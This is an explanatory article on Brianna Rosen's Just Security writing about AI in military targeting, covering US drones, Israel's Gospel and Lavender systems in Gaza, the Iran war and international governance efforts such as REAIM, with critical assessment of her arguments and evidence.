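# Brianna Rosen's writing on AI and national security at Just Security

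## Who Brianna Rosen is and what she has written

Brianna Rosen is a researcher on artificial intelligence and national security and a former US government official. Since 2021 she has written for Just Security, an online law and policy journal at New York University (NYU) School of Law. Since 2023 much of that writing has been about AI in war and intelligence: weapons that attack without further orders, software that helps armed forces choose whom to attack, and the rules that governments have proposed for both. She repeatedly complains that public debate has focused on "killer robots" while software that recommends targets to human officers has been used in war with little scrutiny.

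### Career

Rosen earned degrees in international relations, political science and mathematics and worked at research institutes in Washington before entering government. She then spent about a decade as a career civil servant, working mostly on national security and the Middle East. Just Security's editors introduced her in November 2021, noting that under President Obama she had worked in the Office of the Vice President and at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. By then she had moved to Oxford, where she was writing a doctorate in public policy and had managed policy engagement at the university's Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC).

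The US drone programme became one of her main subjects. In a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast interview, *When the War Machine Decides*, she said that her research on military AI had grown out of her work on drones, and that she approached both from a normative standpoint but with long experience of the trade-offs officials face. ELAC's list of her publications fits that account. In the earliest Just Security article on the list, from February 2021, she called for reining in the drones. In another, from May 2023, she asked whether the Pentagon always knows whom it is killing. Her first essay on AI, published that October, was also about drones.

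Her years in government gave her an inside view of how Washington's agencies contribute to a single decision, but not of the foreign systems she later wrote about. She told the Carnegie Council that "we don't know precisely what is going on" with Israel's targeting software, and she considered the secrecy a large part of the problem.

### Just Security and the Reiss Center

Just Security describes itself as an editorially independent, non-partisan daily journal, and its editors say the views on the site are those of the individual authors alone. Its funding comes from the NYU law school, individual donors, and foundations including Craig Newmark Philanthropies and Open Society Foundations.

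The journal is based at the Reiss Center on Law and Security, a research institute within the law school. The Center dates from 2003 and took its present name in 2018 (Reiss Center on Law and Security, *Mission*). Ryan Goodman, who co-founded the journal, has also been a faculty co-director of the Center (Reiss Center on Law and Security, *Just Security*). The Center includes Just Security articles in its own list of publications, among them a June 2025 piece on the US strikes on Iran's nuclear programme that Rosen wrote with two colleagues. The listing reflects the journal's place at the Center and is not evidence that Rosen holds a post there. Her published biographies mention none.

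### Her posts since 2021

Rosen joined Just Security as a senior fellow in the first week of November 2021. On 6 January 2025, the journal's editors-in-chief, Tess Bridgeman and Goodman, gave her a second post, as first director of the initiative described in *Announcing Just Security's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative* (Bridgeman and Goodman, 2025). Just Security said the initiative would analyse how new technology affects security, democracy, foreign policy and rights, and would get technologists and policymakers talking to each other, beginning with a speaker series run jointly with Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. By then Rosen had advised the US and British governments on the global governance of AI and represented the journal at the 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea.

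Her present position is less clear, because three institutions describe it differently. In mid-January 2026, Just Security's *Key Trends that Will Shape Tech Policy in 2026* still listed her as senior fellow and director. Her current Just Security profile, *Brianna Rosen*, lists her as an Executive Editor of the journal and Executive Director of the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy. The Blavatnik School of Government gives her the same Oxford post but the old Just Security titles, on a page that lists her publications up to 14 May 2026. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes those Just Security titles as former positions in its own profile, *Brianna Rosen*, and lists her as its Research Director for Frontier Security.

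The most likely order is senior fellow from 2021, director from 2025, and executive editor at some point after January 2026. She had joined IAPS by about April 2026, when she published a *Foreign Affairs* article that IAPS's *Cyberwar's New Frontier* credits to two of the institute's researchers. The Oxford page is probably out of date. IAPS does not mention the executive editorship, so she may or may not hold it alongside her work there. IAPS also says she co-founded the Oxford programme but does not make clear whether she still runs it.

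### The writings on AI

Just Security lists 46 items under her name. Many concern Iran, Syria or the long aftermath of the September 11 attacks. The items on AI vary in kind, and she gives her own opinions in only some of them.

She argues most fully in her signed essays, beginning with "AI and the Future of Drone Warfare" in October 2023. "Unhuman Killings: AI and Civilian Harm in Gaza" followed in December, and "The AI Presidency", on what Donald Trump's return to office meant for global AI governance, a year later. She co-wrote "Rethinking Responsible Use of Military AI" with Bridgeman, published in September 2024, shortly after the South Korean summit, and "The Trump Administration Has a Cyber Strategy. Does It Have a Plan?" with the former White House cyber official Teddy Nemeroff, published in March 2026.

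Just Security also publishes round-ups of short comments from several experts. Rosen contributed to one on 25 October 2024 about President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, and to another in January 2026 about trends in technology policy. Her entries briefly state her own views, and other people wrote the rest of each page.

Rosen gives her own views as the guest on two podcast episodes in Just Security's catalogue of AI articles, one about the South Korean summit and one about the Paris AI summit of February 2025 (which the catalogue misdates by a year). She is the interviewer on at least five others, with guests including the governance scholar Robert Trager, the chip analyst Lennart Heim, the former White House lawyer Joshua Geltzer, and Jen Easterly, who discusses cybersecurity. The opinions in those episodes are mostly the guests', so a reader who searches the site for "Rosen"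 and quotes the results can easily attribute them to her by mistake.

Explainers are the least personal kind of piece Rosen writes, because they describe what is in a document and show little of what their authors want. She wrote two with Clara Apt in early 2025, one on Biden's executive order on AI infrastructure and one on public responses to the Trump White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan.

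Rosen's last solo essay in the catalogue, which runs to November 2026, is the one from December 2024. After that she mostly interviewed people, wrote explainers and co-wrote pieces. Other outlets published some of her fullest statements on military AI: the Carnegie Council and *War on the Rocks* in 2024, before this change, and IAPS in April 2026.

### "AI power"

The most general statement of Rosen's outlook is her short introduction to a symposium on AI governance, which Just Security published on 18 October 2023. She uses "AI power" to mean the potential of AI to shape "the prospects, options, and attitudes of human beings". Governments exercise this power when they use AI to watch dissidents, track undocumented immigrants or allocate scarce resources, and companies do so when they use software to determine which goods, services or content customers see. States and firms did such things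 long before AI, but in her account AI lets fewer people steer the choices of many more.

Rosen worries that AI power is becoming concentrated in the small group of countries and corporations that control the infrastructure, computing hardware and data needed to build and train advanced models, while others fall behind. The same group then dominates the debate about how to govern AI, which she argues further entrenches the secrecy and opacity of the systems. She asks who benefits from AI power, what rights they have, and whether it creates new duties or alters old ones. She also asks who may properly exercise it, under what conditions, and which institutions and laws could keep its use just and accountable. She leaves the answers to the contributors, among them the legal scholar Simon Chesterman and Arthur Holland Michel, who later interviewed her for the Carnegie Council.

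The definition is so wide that it covers both a shopping recommendation and a list of people to kill. These call for quite different safeguards, and the introduction offers no way to rank them. She also passes over an advantage of concentration, which is that a government can regulate a handful of suppliers more easily than thousands. Control has loosened in one respect since she wrote. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another contributor to the January 2026 round-up in Just Security, noted that Chinese open-source models were spreading widely across the Global South. That lets more people use finished models, but it does much less for anyone who wants to train one, and her claim was mainly about training.

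Her question about proper authority has held up better. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to give up contractual bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen (2026) criticised the designation as unprecedented for an American company and said that no one had publicly established the evidence for it. But she did not want Anthropic to set the limits either. In her view, contracts cannot replace statutes and structured oversight, and OpenAI's rival agreement came out of hurried, closed-door talks without Congress. So by 2026 she had partly answered her 2023 question by arguing that the limits should come from public law.

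### Legal and technical terms

Two bodies of law apply to killing by a state. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* describes it as resting on a balance between military necessity and humanitarian demands. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions such as verifying the target, and refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. For instance, an army may shell an enemy ammunition depot, but not if the gain is slight and the blast would level a crowded apartment block next door.

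International human rights law (IHRL) protects individuals against states in peacetime and, to a disputed extent, in war. It permits lethal force far less readily than international humanitarian law (IHL). If a member of an armed group is asleep at home during an armed conflict, IHL may allow soldiers to kill him, whereas IHRL would ordinarily require police to try to arrest him. The lawfulness of a drone strike far from any battlefield can therefore depend on which of the two applies.

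A lethal autonomous weapons system can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. For example, a drone might circle a valley and dive on whatever its sensors classify as a tank. An AI decision-support system analyses data and offers people options, but uses no force itself. It might search phone records and aerial footage and give an officer a list of houses where fighters may live. In *Transcending weapon systems*, Klaus connects the appeal of such software to the growing number of sensors on the battlefield, whose output is useful only if commanders can process it fast.

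US policy treats autonomous weapons and decision-support systems very differently. The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* (2026) that it does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They blame the lack of scrutiny on a flawed presumption that such systems leave the human role intact. Rosen had pressed the point since the Gaza war began, and told the Carnegie Council that she was shocked in late 2023 to find almost nobody discussing the use of AI in targeting there. More researchers have since taken up the subject. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, also found that autonomous weapons had drawn most of the attention, and SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute,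 compared the risks, law and policy of the two kinds of system.

A human in the loop is a person who must approve a machine's output before anyone acts on it, like the officer who has to sign off each house on the list. In the same interview, Rosen called the debate over autonomy and the human in the loop the wrong question, because everyone already agrees that a human should be there and civilians still die. But the phrase covers both an officer who spends an hour checking a house against other intelligence and one who spends a few seconds pressing a key. Rosen makes this point when she asks whether human review amounts to more than a rubber stamp. She returned to autonomy in her January 2026 entry for Just Security, warning that AI agents able to break into computer networks by themselves may act too fast for meaningful human control.

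Explainability is how well people can understand and account for how a system reached its output. If the software lists a man's house, for example, an explainable system would let the officer find out whether the reason was his phone contacts, his address or a mistyped name. Rosen argues that when no one fully understands how a targeting decision came about, no one is likely to be held accountable for it. She expects outputs to become harder to explain as reports pass between agencies. In her example, a judgement for the president on whether Russia will invade Ukraine may draw on several agencies that each use different algorithms and data, and an early error can compound as reports move up to the president.

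Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. An officer who has approved fifty sound recommendations may approve the fifty-first even though it is wrong. Rosen told the Carnegie Council that people credit machine results with a kind of infallibility, even though algorithms in civilian life often err or invent information. Her civilian examples show that machines make mistakes, but not how often soldiers fail to catch them, which will depend on training, time pressure and what the screen shows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the limits of decision-support systems as something commanders can manage, and recommends practical ways to reduce the risk. Figures on how often officers overrule the software would help to settle how serious the problem is, but Rosen finds that public debate lacks information about the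 type and level of human review.

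## AI in targeting: US drones and the war in Gaza

In a Just Security essay on drones published on 3 October 2023, four days before Hamas attacked Israel, Rosen warned about software that compiles target lists. In December she made much the same argument about Israel's air campaign, this time with supporting figures.

### The drone essay

Rosen began with Replicator, a Pentagon plan that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced that August. To offset China's advantage in ships and missiles, the Pentagon aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Rosen expected such drones to communicate with each other, attack in swarms, and endanger civilians more than earlier drone strikes had.

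Her main concern, though, is how targets are chosen before any drone takes off. She predicted that proprietary algorithms would sift intelligence data and drone footage to compile target lists, which people would then approve. Officers would still approve each use of lethal force, but software would have shaped their options.

Rosen told the Carnegie Council that the Defense and State Departments, several intelligence agencies and the White House all contribute to US drone operations, so the errors she expects to compound between agencies could be fatal here. She says military and intelligence agencies are building their own secret AI tools on assumptions they do not share with key policymakers. For example, one agency's software might label a phone as a courier's, another agency's software might use that label to map a network, and the military might then attack a house on the map. If the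 label was wrong, the officers who ordered the strike may have no access to the tool that produced it, and even the agency that owns the tool may be unable to explain its output. Rosen concludes that officials will be unable to explain why they mistakenly killed a particular person and will find it easy to blame a machine.

"Impossible" is too strong a word for the difficulty of tracing an error, because if each agency logs its tools' inputs and outputs, an investigator with the right clearances can find the wrong label without understanding the algorithm. Secrecy between agencies is therefore a larger obstacle in Rosen's account than the algorithm's opacity, and easier to remove. But she has good reason to distrust general assurances, since officials once promoted the conventional drone programme as "legal, ethical, and wise" too. President Biden's policy on drone strikes was not legally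 binding, a president could suspend it in secret, and by her account it covered only a fraction of strikes outside the main war zones.

One of Rosen's four recommendations is a government-wide policy on AI in drone warfare, because the Pentagon's directives do not necessarily apply to the intelligence agencies that help find and vet targets. Of the four, this follows most directly from her argument, since an error like the mislabelled phone arises between agencies and no single agency's rules would catch it.

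She also wants a two-person rule for all drone operations, an idea from the Cold War, when at least two authorised people had to be present whenever anyone repaired, moved or used a nuclear weapon. The rule works well against sabotage or a slip of the hand, because a second person is unlikely to share the malice or make the same slip. But both people may share a misplaced trust in software. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer misses one wrong target in five. Two reviewers working independently would both miss it only one time in 25. If both trust the same score on the same screen, the second will pass nearly everything the first has passed, and the failure rate will stay close to one in five. A second reviewer would add much more by seeing the raw intelligence without the software's verdict, or by having the job of arguing against the strike, but Rosen specifies neither.

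Third, she proposes that drones strike within seconds or minutes of a human's approval, not days or months later, and never hunt independently for people on a list that humans approved earlier. The information behind an approval can become outdated. If an officer approves a man's car as a target on Monday, he may have lent it to his brother by Thursday. A short gap also makes responsibility clearer, because the officer has approved a strike in particular circumstances, not just a name. For bridges and depots, which planners may choose days ahead, a last check just before the attack would serve the same purpose.

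Finally, Rosen asks for routine audits of the AI systems, in which people would use other AI tools to look for flaws and bias. Agencies would brief the results to members of Congress such as the Gang of Eight, the leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence briefings, and publish a redacted version. An audit could show, for example, that a system errs more often about men who change phones frequently, a pattern that officers judging single cases would probably miss. A family would not learn from it why a missile hit their house. Audits would also require reliable records of the dead, and five months earlier Rosen had asked whether the Pentagon always knows whom it has killed.

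### What became of Replicator

The Pentagon appears to have missed its deadline. T.S. Allen, who ran the programme's first phase, said his team had helped supply hundreds of drones by the time he left in early summer 2025, with thousands more on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also gives "hundreds", citing one former official who may well be Allen. The exact number is classified. Hicks and Sherman, in *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history of the programme, maintain that it was on track when they left office in January 2025 and that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since.

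The Pentagon has since sought far more money. Replicator's first phase cost about $1 billion over two years. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command. It then asked Congress to raise the group's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026). By July 2026 the group was due to become a deputy office under a new manager for unmanned systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he hopes to establish by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two weeks later he was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B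 for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026).

Rosen described Replicator as a plan for thousands of autonomous weapons, which was somewhat imprecise because Hicks had also spoken of sensor pods and of ground vehicles to carry supplies. Rosen's complaint about secrecy has more support. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress have said that they found it hard to get information about the programme. Hicks and Sherman answer that they held dozens of classified briefings for Congress and said little in public to avoid helping China. The war in Gaza was a much better test of whether Rosen was right about target lists, because Replicator mainly bought drones, and the lists come from other software.

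### The Gaza essay

In *Unhuman Killings*, published in Just Security on 15 December 2023, Rosen argued that AI was helping the Israeli military attack more targets, faster, probably without fully vetting each one. She was disputing Israeli officials' claim that AI made their strikes more precise. The system she discusses most is Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which combines intercepted communications, informants' reports, satellite images, drone footage and other data to identify targets. The Israeli military has confirmed that it used Gospel to "produce targets at a fast pace".

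In Rosen's account, AI raises the tempo of attacks and widens the pool of people and places that an armed force can attack. In earlier wars in Gaza, Israel ran out of known targets. Analysts mostly left junior fighters alone because finding one took more effort than his death was worth militarily. Software makes the search much easier, so that restraint disappears. Officers then have more targets to verify and less time for each, so they are more likely to mistake civilians for fighters.

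Her evidence on speed comes largely from Israel. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day, half of which Israel attacked. Rosen later told the Carnegie Council that AI had also generated the 50, which removes Kochavi's contrast between targeting with and without the machine. The military also announced more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the 2023 war. Rosen writes that Israel attacked roughly 25,000 targets in just over two months, more than four times as many as in previous wars in Gaza, but she does not say who counted them.

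Rosen relies on the Israeli scholar Yagil Levy for figures on civilian deaths. He calculated in the newspaper *Haaretz* that civilians made up 30 to 40% of the dead in Israel's campaigns in Gaza from 2012 to 2023, and more than 60% in the new war. Israel estimated that two civilians died for every Hamas fighter, which works out at 67%, and an Israeli military spokesperson called this ratio "tremendously positive". The disagreement was therefore less about the proportion than about whether it was acceptable.

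Her most technical point comes from a 2021 report by JINSA, an American think tank. Israel's developers had billions of pieces of intelligence about how militants behave, but the military had not kept records of the potential targets its analysts examined and rejected. Software that learns only from confirmed targets has no examples of innocent people who resemble them, such as a taxi driver who takes calls from twenty fighters a week. Israel may have started keeping records of rejected targets since 2021.

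Rosen ends with twelve questions for Israel. She asks what the systems are, how Israel developed and tested them, what protects them from errors and tampering, and whether officials can explain their outputs. She also asks about error rates and whether they vary by type of target. She wants to know how many targets the software generates each day, what share the military approves, how long people spend checking each one, and how senior those people are. The other questions cover intelligence from the United States and other allies, the use of AI to predict civilian harm, and how Israel investigates mistakes and holds people accountable.

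She proposes using the time that AI saves to exercise more caution. If software can do a week's analysis in an hour, commanders have time to pause, check targets again and consider alternatives to an attack.

### How long a real review takes

An illustrative calculation shows why her questions about time and staff matter. If people had to review all 12,000 of Israel's targets in 27 days, they would have to review about 444 a day. At 20 minutes each, that would take 148 hours a day, or the work of 18 to 19 people on eight-hour shifts. Not all of the targets need have come from AI, however; analysts may have found many by other means, or before the war.

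A large army can easily find 19 people, so speed alone does not make review impossible. Rosen somewhat overstates the difficulty when she suggests that officers may simply be unable to keep up with the pace. The number of people needed depends heavily on the time per target. At two hours each, the same list would occupy 111 people, and if they all had to be experienced intelligence officers or military lawyers, there might not be enough of them. At 20 seconds each, one person could clear the day's list in two and a half hours, and a human would still be in the loop, as in the other two cases.

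Her advice to slow down is compatible with her earlier advice to strike within minutes of approval, because the two concern different intervals. She wants more time between the software's nomination of a target and an officer's approval, and less time between approval and the strike. A force would follow both pieces of advice if software listed a house at 9:00, reviewers checked it for two hours, an officer approved the attack at 11:00, and a missile hit at 11:05. An officer who approved the house in 20 seconds and left it on a list for a week would be ignoring both. Under her approach, some genuine targets will move before the review ends, and the force will have to let them go.

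### How much of the harm came from AI

Rosen claims only that AI "may partially explain" the deaths. She lists other causes, including Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians, looser Israeli rules about which targets justified a risk to civilians, bombs with large blast areas, and unguided munitions, which the US intelligence community estimated were nearly half of those used. In March 2024 she told the Carnegie Council that nobody knew how much of the death toll was due to AI.

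By her figures, the civilian share of deaths rose from between 30 and 40% to over 60%. A faster tempo of strikes raises the number of deaths, but does not by itself raise the civilian share. Four times as many strikes of the same kind would have left that share unchanged, so the rise means that something about the strikes or their setting had changed. A wider pool of targets could explain the rise, if bombing a junior fighter at home kills as many neighbours as bombing a commander. Looser rules or unguided bombs could also explain it, even without AI.

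On 3 April 2024, the magazine +972 reported on another Israeli system, Lavender, which scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants. Those who scored above a certain threshold became potential targets. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) write in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that Lavender initially flagged up to 37,000 people and that the threshold shifted. People set the threshold, and the software lets them add thousands of weaker suspects at once by lowering it.

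Intelligence officers told +972 that they spent about 20 seconds on each name, often just long enough to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Names then went into a program called Where's Daddy, which alerted soldiers when a suspect returned home. This meant very little time before approval and possibly a long wait after it, the opposite of what Rosen recommends.

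Rosen discussed the report the day it came out, in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*. She did not confirm the 20-second figure, but thought automation bias was clearly a factor. She also suspected the true error rate was higher than 10%, because it depends on whom Israel counts as a militant. If belonging to the wrong WhatsApp group or frequently moving house counts as evidence, many refugees will fit the pattern.

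The Israeli military replies that its systems only assist human analysts and that +972 exaggerated their role. This is hard to assess without figures on review times and rejected nominations, which Rosen had requested in December. The reply also does not refute her main point, since she never claimed that the software acted alone. Her evidence that AI sped up targeting is strong because it comes from the military's own statements, but she relies mostly on anonymous accounts to show that officers rubber-stamped the results, which makes that claim weaker.

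Later publications add less independent evidence than their number suggests, because many of them, including Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), take the 20-second figure from +972. Human Rights Watch's own earlier research is more useful here. It documented four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Figures also change as people repeat them. Scharf and Bazzy cite Rosen for the claim that roughly 25,000 deaths resulted from strikes on targets that AI identified, but they appear to have misread her. Her 25,000 is the number of targets attacked, and she does not attribute all of them to AI.

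One strike they describe suggests that human decisions mattered at least as much as software errors. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI tool to analyse the calls of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, and estimate where he was. Officers approved the attack despite warnings that killing him would mean destroying several apartment buildings. It killed him and more than 125 civilians. The tool had found the right man, and the civilians died because commanders accepted the expected harm. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) reach a compatible conclusion about Gospel and Lavender in *Designing Lawful Military AI*. They argue that both systems could in principle pass a legal review of new weapons, and that the problem lies more in how armed forces use them to choose and check targets.

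Rosen goes too far in the other direction when she says that, with more than 31,000 people dead, she cannot imagine a counterfactual in which AI saved lives. Even a terrible death toll does not show whether a particular tool made individual strikes more or less accurate. Finding out would require comparing strikes with and without the tool under the same rules, and only Israel has the data. On the available evidence, AI probably allowed Israel to attack so many minor targets so quickly, while permissive rules and heavy bombs strongly affected how many civilians died in each attack.

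Renic and Schwarz, in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, doubt that commanders would ever use AI to slow down, because they think these systems exist to find more targets rather than to choose them more carefully. Rosen, who partly agrees, told the Carnegie Council that AI could reduce civilian harm in principle but probably would not in practice unless political leaders made that a goal and trained soldiers accordingly. Human Rights Watch goes further and wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adopted safeguards. It also makes a legal argument that strengthens Rosen's case: a force that creates time pressure by choosing a faster method cannot use that pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions.

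### The war with Iran

In April 2024 Rosen said that the United States had not yet publicly relied on such tools in a war, but that this was "definitely coming". American forces reportedly used one such tool, the Maven Smart System, when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The system, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir, included Anthropic's model Claude. According to Common Dreams, *The Washington Post* reported that it helped commanders select 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

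On the first day of the war on Iran, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolgirls, by Iran's count. Many critics blamed AI. The Arms Control Association, in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, found it unclear whether AI played any part, and GZERO Media observed that people now blame AI even when there is no evidence anyone used it. The strike is therefore poor evidence for Rosen's argument, at least until investigators establish how the school became a target.

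The speed of the campaign is better evidence. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day at 20 minutes each would take about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. According to Chatham House (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Neither statement shows how long his officers spent on each target.

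## International rules for military AI

Beyond the general law of armed conflict, no binding international agreement governed how Israeli officers in Gaza or American officers in the war with Iran used software to choose targets. Governments have discussed such rules mainly in two forums. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce voluntary principles for every military use of AI. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, have argued for more than a decade over whether to write binding rules for autonomous weapons alone. Rosen has put most of her hopes in voluntary measures.

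### The Seoul summit

Delegates from more than 90 countries met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024 for the second REAIM summit. The first, in The Hague in 2023, had ended with a broad Call to Action. The Seoul organisers wanted to turn it into something more practical, and they called the result the Blueprint for Action.

Rosen summarised the Blueprint in the Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024). The document, which is not legally binding, covers all military uses of AI, from logistics to intelligence, with particular attention to weapons, decision-support systems and cyber operations. Governments that endorse it accept that humans remain responsible for what AI systems do, that international humanitarian law and international human rights law apply, and that lawyers should review the technology. They also agree to keep humans in control of any use of nuclear weapons, as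 AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

Sixty-one countries endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, Britain, France, Pakistan and Ukraine. Roughly 30 other countries present did not. China had endorsed the Call to Action a year earlier but did not endorse the Blueprint. Russia also declined, and Israel has endorsed neither REAIM document.

In Just Security's *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024), Rosen called the principles "quite banal", meaning they were the least that experts could agree on, which made it worse that a third of the governments refused them. She concluded that the idea of "responsible AI" is in dispute because democracies take a more values-driven approach than authoritarian states.

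Self-interest explains the pattern at least as well. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* reports that South Korean officials said the Blueprint covered much the same ground as Washington's own declaration, so the United States gave up nothing by endorsing it. Israel, a democracy, was using the technology in a war and had more to lose. Rosen was also encouraged by Chinese delegates who privately told a session that they were worried about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. But a government can worry about another country's targeting without accepting limits on its own.

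### What "responsible AI" leaves out

A month before the summit, Rosen (2024) set out her position more fully in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, written for the magazine *War on the Rocks*. She thinks policymakers go wrong by treating military AI as one thing, like nuclear weapons or ballistic missiles. A program that schedules lorry repairs and one that proposes people to bomb may use similar methods, but a rule that suits one will be useless or absurd for the other. She wants governments to discuss specific uses, or at least groups of similar uses.

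She also objects to the word "military". As in her drone essay, she points out that rules for armed forces alone do not cover the intelligence agencies that help find targets.

Rosen's last objection is to using "responsible AI" as the main standard. She borrows a question from Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, who asks whether it is responsible for a government to accept stricter limits than the law imposes if AI gives an adversary a decisive advantage. Rosen does not answer, but she takes the question as evidence that "responsible" is too vague to settle disputes. Diplomats had the same trouble in cybersecurity talks, where "security" and "rights" meant different things to different governments.

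### Gaps in the existing rules

The United States, Britain and Russia have all maintained that international humanitarian law is sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons. Rosen considers this "largely correct", since using AI does not change a state's duties, including the duty not to deliberately attack civilians. But she objects that much of the technology falls outside the procedures meant to keep weapons lawful.

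One such procedure comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. A missile plainly needs such a review, but software that ranks houses for an officer to consider may not, because a government can argue that it only supplies information. Lawyers could reply that an army which finds most of its targets with software has adopted a new method of warfare, but Article 36 does not settle the point. The gap is also wider than Rosen indicates, because neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol, though the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

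The Political Declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, has a different gap. The countries that endorse it, more than 50 by August 2024, undertake to make their "military organizations" adopt its principles. Rosen points out that this wording leaves out civilian intelligence agencies such as the CIA and Mossad, even when they use AI to find targets for an air force. An air force could therefore follow every principle in the Declaration and still bomb a house that the CIA had picked out using software the Declaration doesn't cover.

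Even a perfectly worded agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, and outsiders can often recognise a drone strike from the wreckage, but the wreckage does not show whether AI helped choose the target. Many weapons can also switch between modes with and without AI. Rosen concludes that cheating would be much easier than under conventional arms control.

This is as much a problem for voluntary rules as for treaties, since outsiders cannot see whether a government keeps its own policy. States have not always insisted on inspections, and in 1995 the parties to the CCW banned blinding laser weapons without any inspection system. But soldiers can examine a captured laser, whereas a captured drone may reveal little about the software used to send it. The logs that could help trace an error in a drone strike would also help outsiders check compliance, if the government that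 holds them is willing to hand them over.

### Her remedies

Rosen wants more countries to join the Political Declaration, and she wants the United States to use its leverage to press Israel in particular to join. She also wants the declaration's principles to cover every defence-related use of AI, inside or outside the military chain of command.

Rosen asks governments to publish their national strategies, to declassify, with redactions, their procedures for using AI in intelligence and in decisions to use force, and to compile examples of responsible use. Governments are least likely to volunteer their failures, but including them would make the examples more useful by helping other armies learn when officers wrongly trust a machine.

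Her proposal for shared legal interpretations is more promising. Almost everyone agrees that IHL applies to AI, but they have not worked out what it requires in particular cases. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a house after looking at the software's recommendation for 20 seconds. Has he done everything feasible to verify the target, as the law demands? Would two minutes and access to the original phone intercepts be enough? Rosen wants lawyers from allied and rival states to go through such cases together. Her model is the Oxford Process, in which international lawyers did similar work on cyberspace.

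Rosen would start with NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because they already share secrets. Talks with China and the Global South would begin from a common interest in stability rather than shared values. States with less money and expertise would also receive technical tools and training, because they need to be able to test their software to keep a promise to use only reliable software.

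### Policy or law

In her October 2023 essay, Rosen wrote that policy guidance is "not a substitute for the protections that the law affords". She cited President Biden's easily suspended rules on drone strikes as her example. By August 2024 she thought that the solution to AI's governance problems "may lie more at the level of policy than law".

Rosen's 2023 and 2024 statements are partly compatible. In 2023 she was asking what protects people best, and in 2024 what governments might do. She thought a treaty unlikely because states do not want to ban useful tools or reveal secret ones. She could prefer law and still recommend policy when no new law was available, and in both years she wanted existing law to apply as a baseline.

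But her September 2024 article for the Carnegie Council went further, arguing that lessons from drone warfare suggest non-binding instruments, such as rules of engagement and codes of conduct, "may be more effective in practice". A year earlier, she had seen the weakness of policy in the same drone programme, and she gives no example of a drone policy that succeeded where law had failed. There is a plausible argument for her claim, since officers follow detailed rules of engagement every day while a treaty may require only that they take feasible precautions, but a commander can change rules of engagement overnight.

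Rosen called for statutes when writing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, which suggests a better way to combine the two views. A country can pass a domestic law without Russia's consent, so she could favour binding law at home and voluntary agreements abroad, although she has not put it in those terms.

Supporters of a treaty think this gives up too soon. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in July 2023 that states should agree within three years to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with IHL. He again called the matter urgent in an August 2024 report drawing on the views of 73 states (Klare and Liang, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, 2024). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control and are too complex to understand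 or explain. It calls for state action in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026).

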